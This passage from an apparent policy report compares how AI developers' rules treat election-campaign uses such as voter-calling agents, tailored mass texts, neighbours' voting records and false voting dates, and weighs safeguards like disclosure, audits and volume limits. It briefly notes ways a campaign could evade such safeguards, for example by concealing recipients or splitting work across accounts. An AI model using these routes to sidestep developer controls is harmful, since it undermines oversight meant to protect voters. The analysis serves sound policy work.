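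| Run an agent that calls voters | Refuse | Help with proof of consent and disclosure | Help where the law allows it |
| Reveal neighbours' voting records | Refuse a campaign; unclear for others | Refuse, and offer a milder message | Help where the law allows it |
| Give false voting dates | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The answer to a question about where to vote mainly has to be right for the person's address. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to give that answer but don't allow a campaign to build a public chatbot that gives it. Questions about someone's right to vote are harder. If a person with a criminal conviction asks whether they can vote, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any advice about that individual's legal rights before it reaches them. An agent may explain the state's rule in general terms and link to the election office. It probably can't tell that person "yes, you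 can vote" without a review, although hearing this might well get them to the polls.

When someone requests a neutral reminder to vote, the developer should check the date and the link, because an error in a mass text could mislead a million people. The developer needs to know who is asking only if it bans partisan mobilisation, in which case it also needs to know who will receive the text. A party could conceal this information by asking only for the wording. Refusing would prevent almost nothing, because the party could write the two-sentence reminder itself.

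All three positions support helping to write a partisan script for volunteers, provided the script is truthful. A good reason to treat a script differently from an agent is that each volunteer can refuse to read a false claim, notice that someone is upset, and answer for what they say. Scale is a less convincing reason, since a thousand volunteers reading one script could speak to more voters than the Wisconsin agent did. The developer can make the script more useful by including questions about when and how the person will vote, which raised turnout in Pennsylvania when callers asked them.

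If a campaign asks for 50,000 tailored texts, the developer needs to know whether the state lets the campaign use its voter file this way, and which details the model will use. Writing to someone in Spanish or giving their polling place is helpful, but guessing their religion or fears is intrusive and could well be illegal in Europe. Tailoring also makes the texts much harder to check. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person about 139 hours, and if one in a hundred contained an error, 500 people would get bad information. The benefit may be small, since adding people's names to texts made no difference in San Mateo. A campaign could avoid most of the risk by having the model write one template in each language, checking those, and filling in the polling places from official data.

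When a campaign wants an AI agent to call voters, the most important fact is whether those voters have consented. So even a developer that follows only the law should refuse if the campaign wants to call everyone on a purchased list. If consent is on record, Anthropic appears to allow the calls as long as the agent tells people that it is AI. OpenAI bans robocalls for campaigning. A nonpartisan helpline is different, because voters choose to call it and nobody is arguing for a candidate.

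Requests to tell people whether their neighbours voted cause the sharpest disagreement, because the message can be true, lawful and very effective. The Michigan letter that did this supported no party, so OpenAI's campaigning ban wouldn't cover a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban intimidation, and Anthropic also bans using Claude to shame people, which is arguably how the letter worked. The neighbours never agreed to have a stranger publicise their records. The letter that gave only the household's own record had about 60% of the effect, and VoteAmerica's reminder that voting is public record was milder still. A developer can reasonably refuse to name neighbours and suggest one of these messages instead.

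No position supports helping someone send voters false voting dates, whoever asks and however few people would get them. Requests with other purposes are harder. An election office might want an example of a fake message for a public warning, and such a warning seemed to protect students in a mock election. The model can help by describing the trick or by writing an example that nobody could mistake for a real notice. A campaign may also get the date wrong by accident, in which case the model should correct it rather than assume the campaign meant to deceive voters.

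### What do the safeguards cost, and do they work?

**Links to official sources** are easy to add and worth including in every answer about voting. They let people check a deadline, although many won't. Practical information doesn't seem to weaken a reminder, since the texts that raised turnout among young voters in 2016 gave a polling place or a link to find it. Chatbots often leave out official links unless told to include them, as ChatGPT did in the States United test. A campaign's agent may lack the safeguards that a developer adds to its own app. Claude's banner, for example, appears on Claude.ai, so the campaign would have to add the link itself.

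**Disclosure at first contact** could reduce goodwill somewhat, although AI didn't make people less willing to take part in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment. If disclosure halved the number of conversations in the Wisconsin example, the campaign would lose about 110 to 180 of its 2,600 to 6,700 extra votes. The loss could be larger if mentioning AI in the opening text also led people to ignore the reminder. Nobody appears to have tested how disclosure affects turnout, though a campaign could easily do so by including it in a random half of its texts. Anthropic requires disclosure at the start of each chat or in the product itself. Like the state laws, this rule leaves some doubt about whether an opening text that a person writes needs a disclosure.

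**Opt-outs** reduce turnout very little. If 2% of a million people asked a campaign to stop texting them, it would generate about 44 fewer votes in a high-salience election and 116 fewer in a low-salience one, assuming those people respond to texts as much as everyone else. They probably respond less, so the true loss should be smaller. An opt-out spares people further texts from that sender, but there is no good evidence yet on whether it also reduces their resentment of campaigns.

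**Verified campaign accounts** would let a developer know who is responsible when something goes wrong. American phone companies already make most political texters prove who they are, and a developer could keep costs down by accepting the same proof. Verification would still burden a new civic group or a few volunteers building an app in the last month of a campaign. It would do little to stop deliberate fraud, since someone like the consultant behind the fake Biden call could use an ordinary account and never mention an election. It is more useful for giving legitimate campaigns quick access to a human reviewer if the developer suspends them by mistake.

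**Volume limits** would do little to limit mass texting, because a campaign needs the model only once to write a text that ordinary software then sends to a million people. The Wisconsin agent had about 500 conversations a day, so a limit of 1,000 wouldn't have affected it. A limit would restrict the 50,000 tailored texts, and it could slow a faulty agent before it misled many people. But a campaign could split its work between accounts, and a low limit might shut down a legitimate agent on the day before an election, when voters have the most questions. An alert that brings in a person to check unusual activity would avoid such a shutdown.

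**Opening conversation logs to auditors** would fill the biggest gap in the evidence. Researchers can question ChatGPT themselves, but they can't see what a campaign's agent tells voters in private. If about 6% of answers were harmful, checking 530 randomly chosen conversations would measure the rate to within about two percentage points, and would take roughly 44 hours at five minutes each. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because people tell these agents a lot about themselves. An auditor should therefore see a sample without names or phone numbers, and the campaign should delete the full logs soon after the election.

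A developer that promises to treat parties equally can test much of that promise at little expense. It can send the model the same request for a turnout script twice, changing only the party, and compare the refusals and the quality of the results. Anthropic runs a related test on political questions, and its models scored 95% and 96% for treating different viewpoints fairly. That test doesn't measure whether each party's campaigns get the same help, or the same treatment when Anthropic suspects a violation. OpenAI can grant selected partners exceptions to its rules. If it does so for campaign work, it should publish the terms and offer them to every party.

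A developer can make sure that both parties get the same help, but it can't promise them the same number of extra votes. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude raised support for the more liberal position by 26 points and for the more conservative one by 12. The two sets of arguments went to different people, so the gap may reflect the audience rather than the model. A similar gap in turnout could arise because one party has more supporters who need a reminder.
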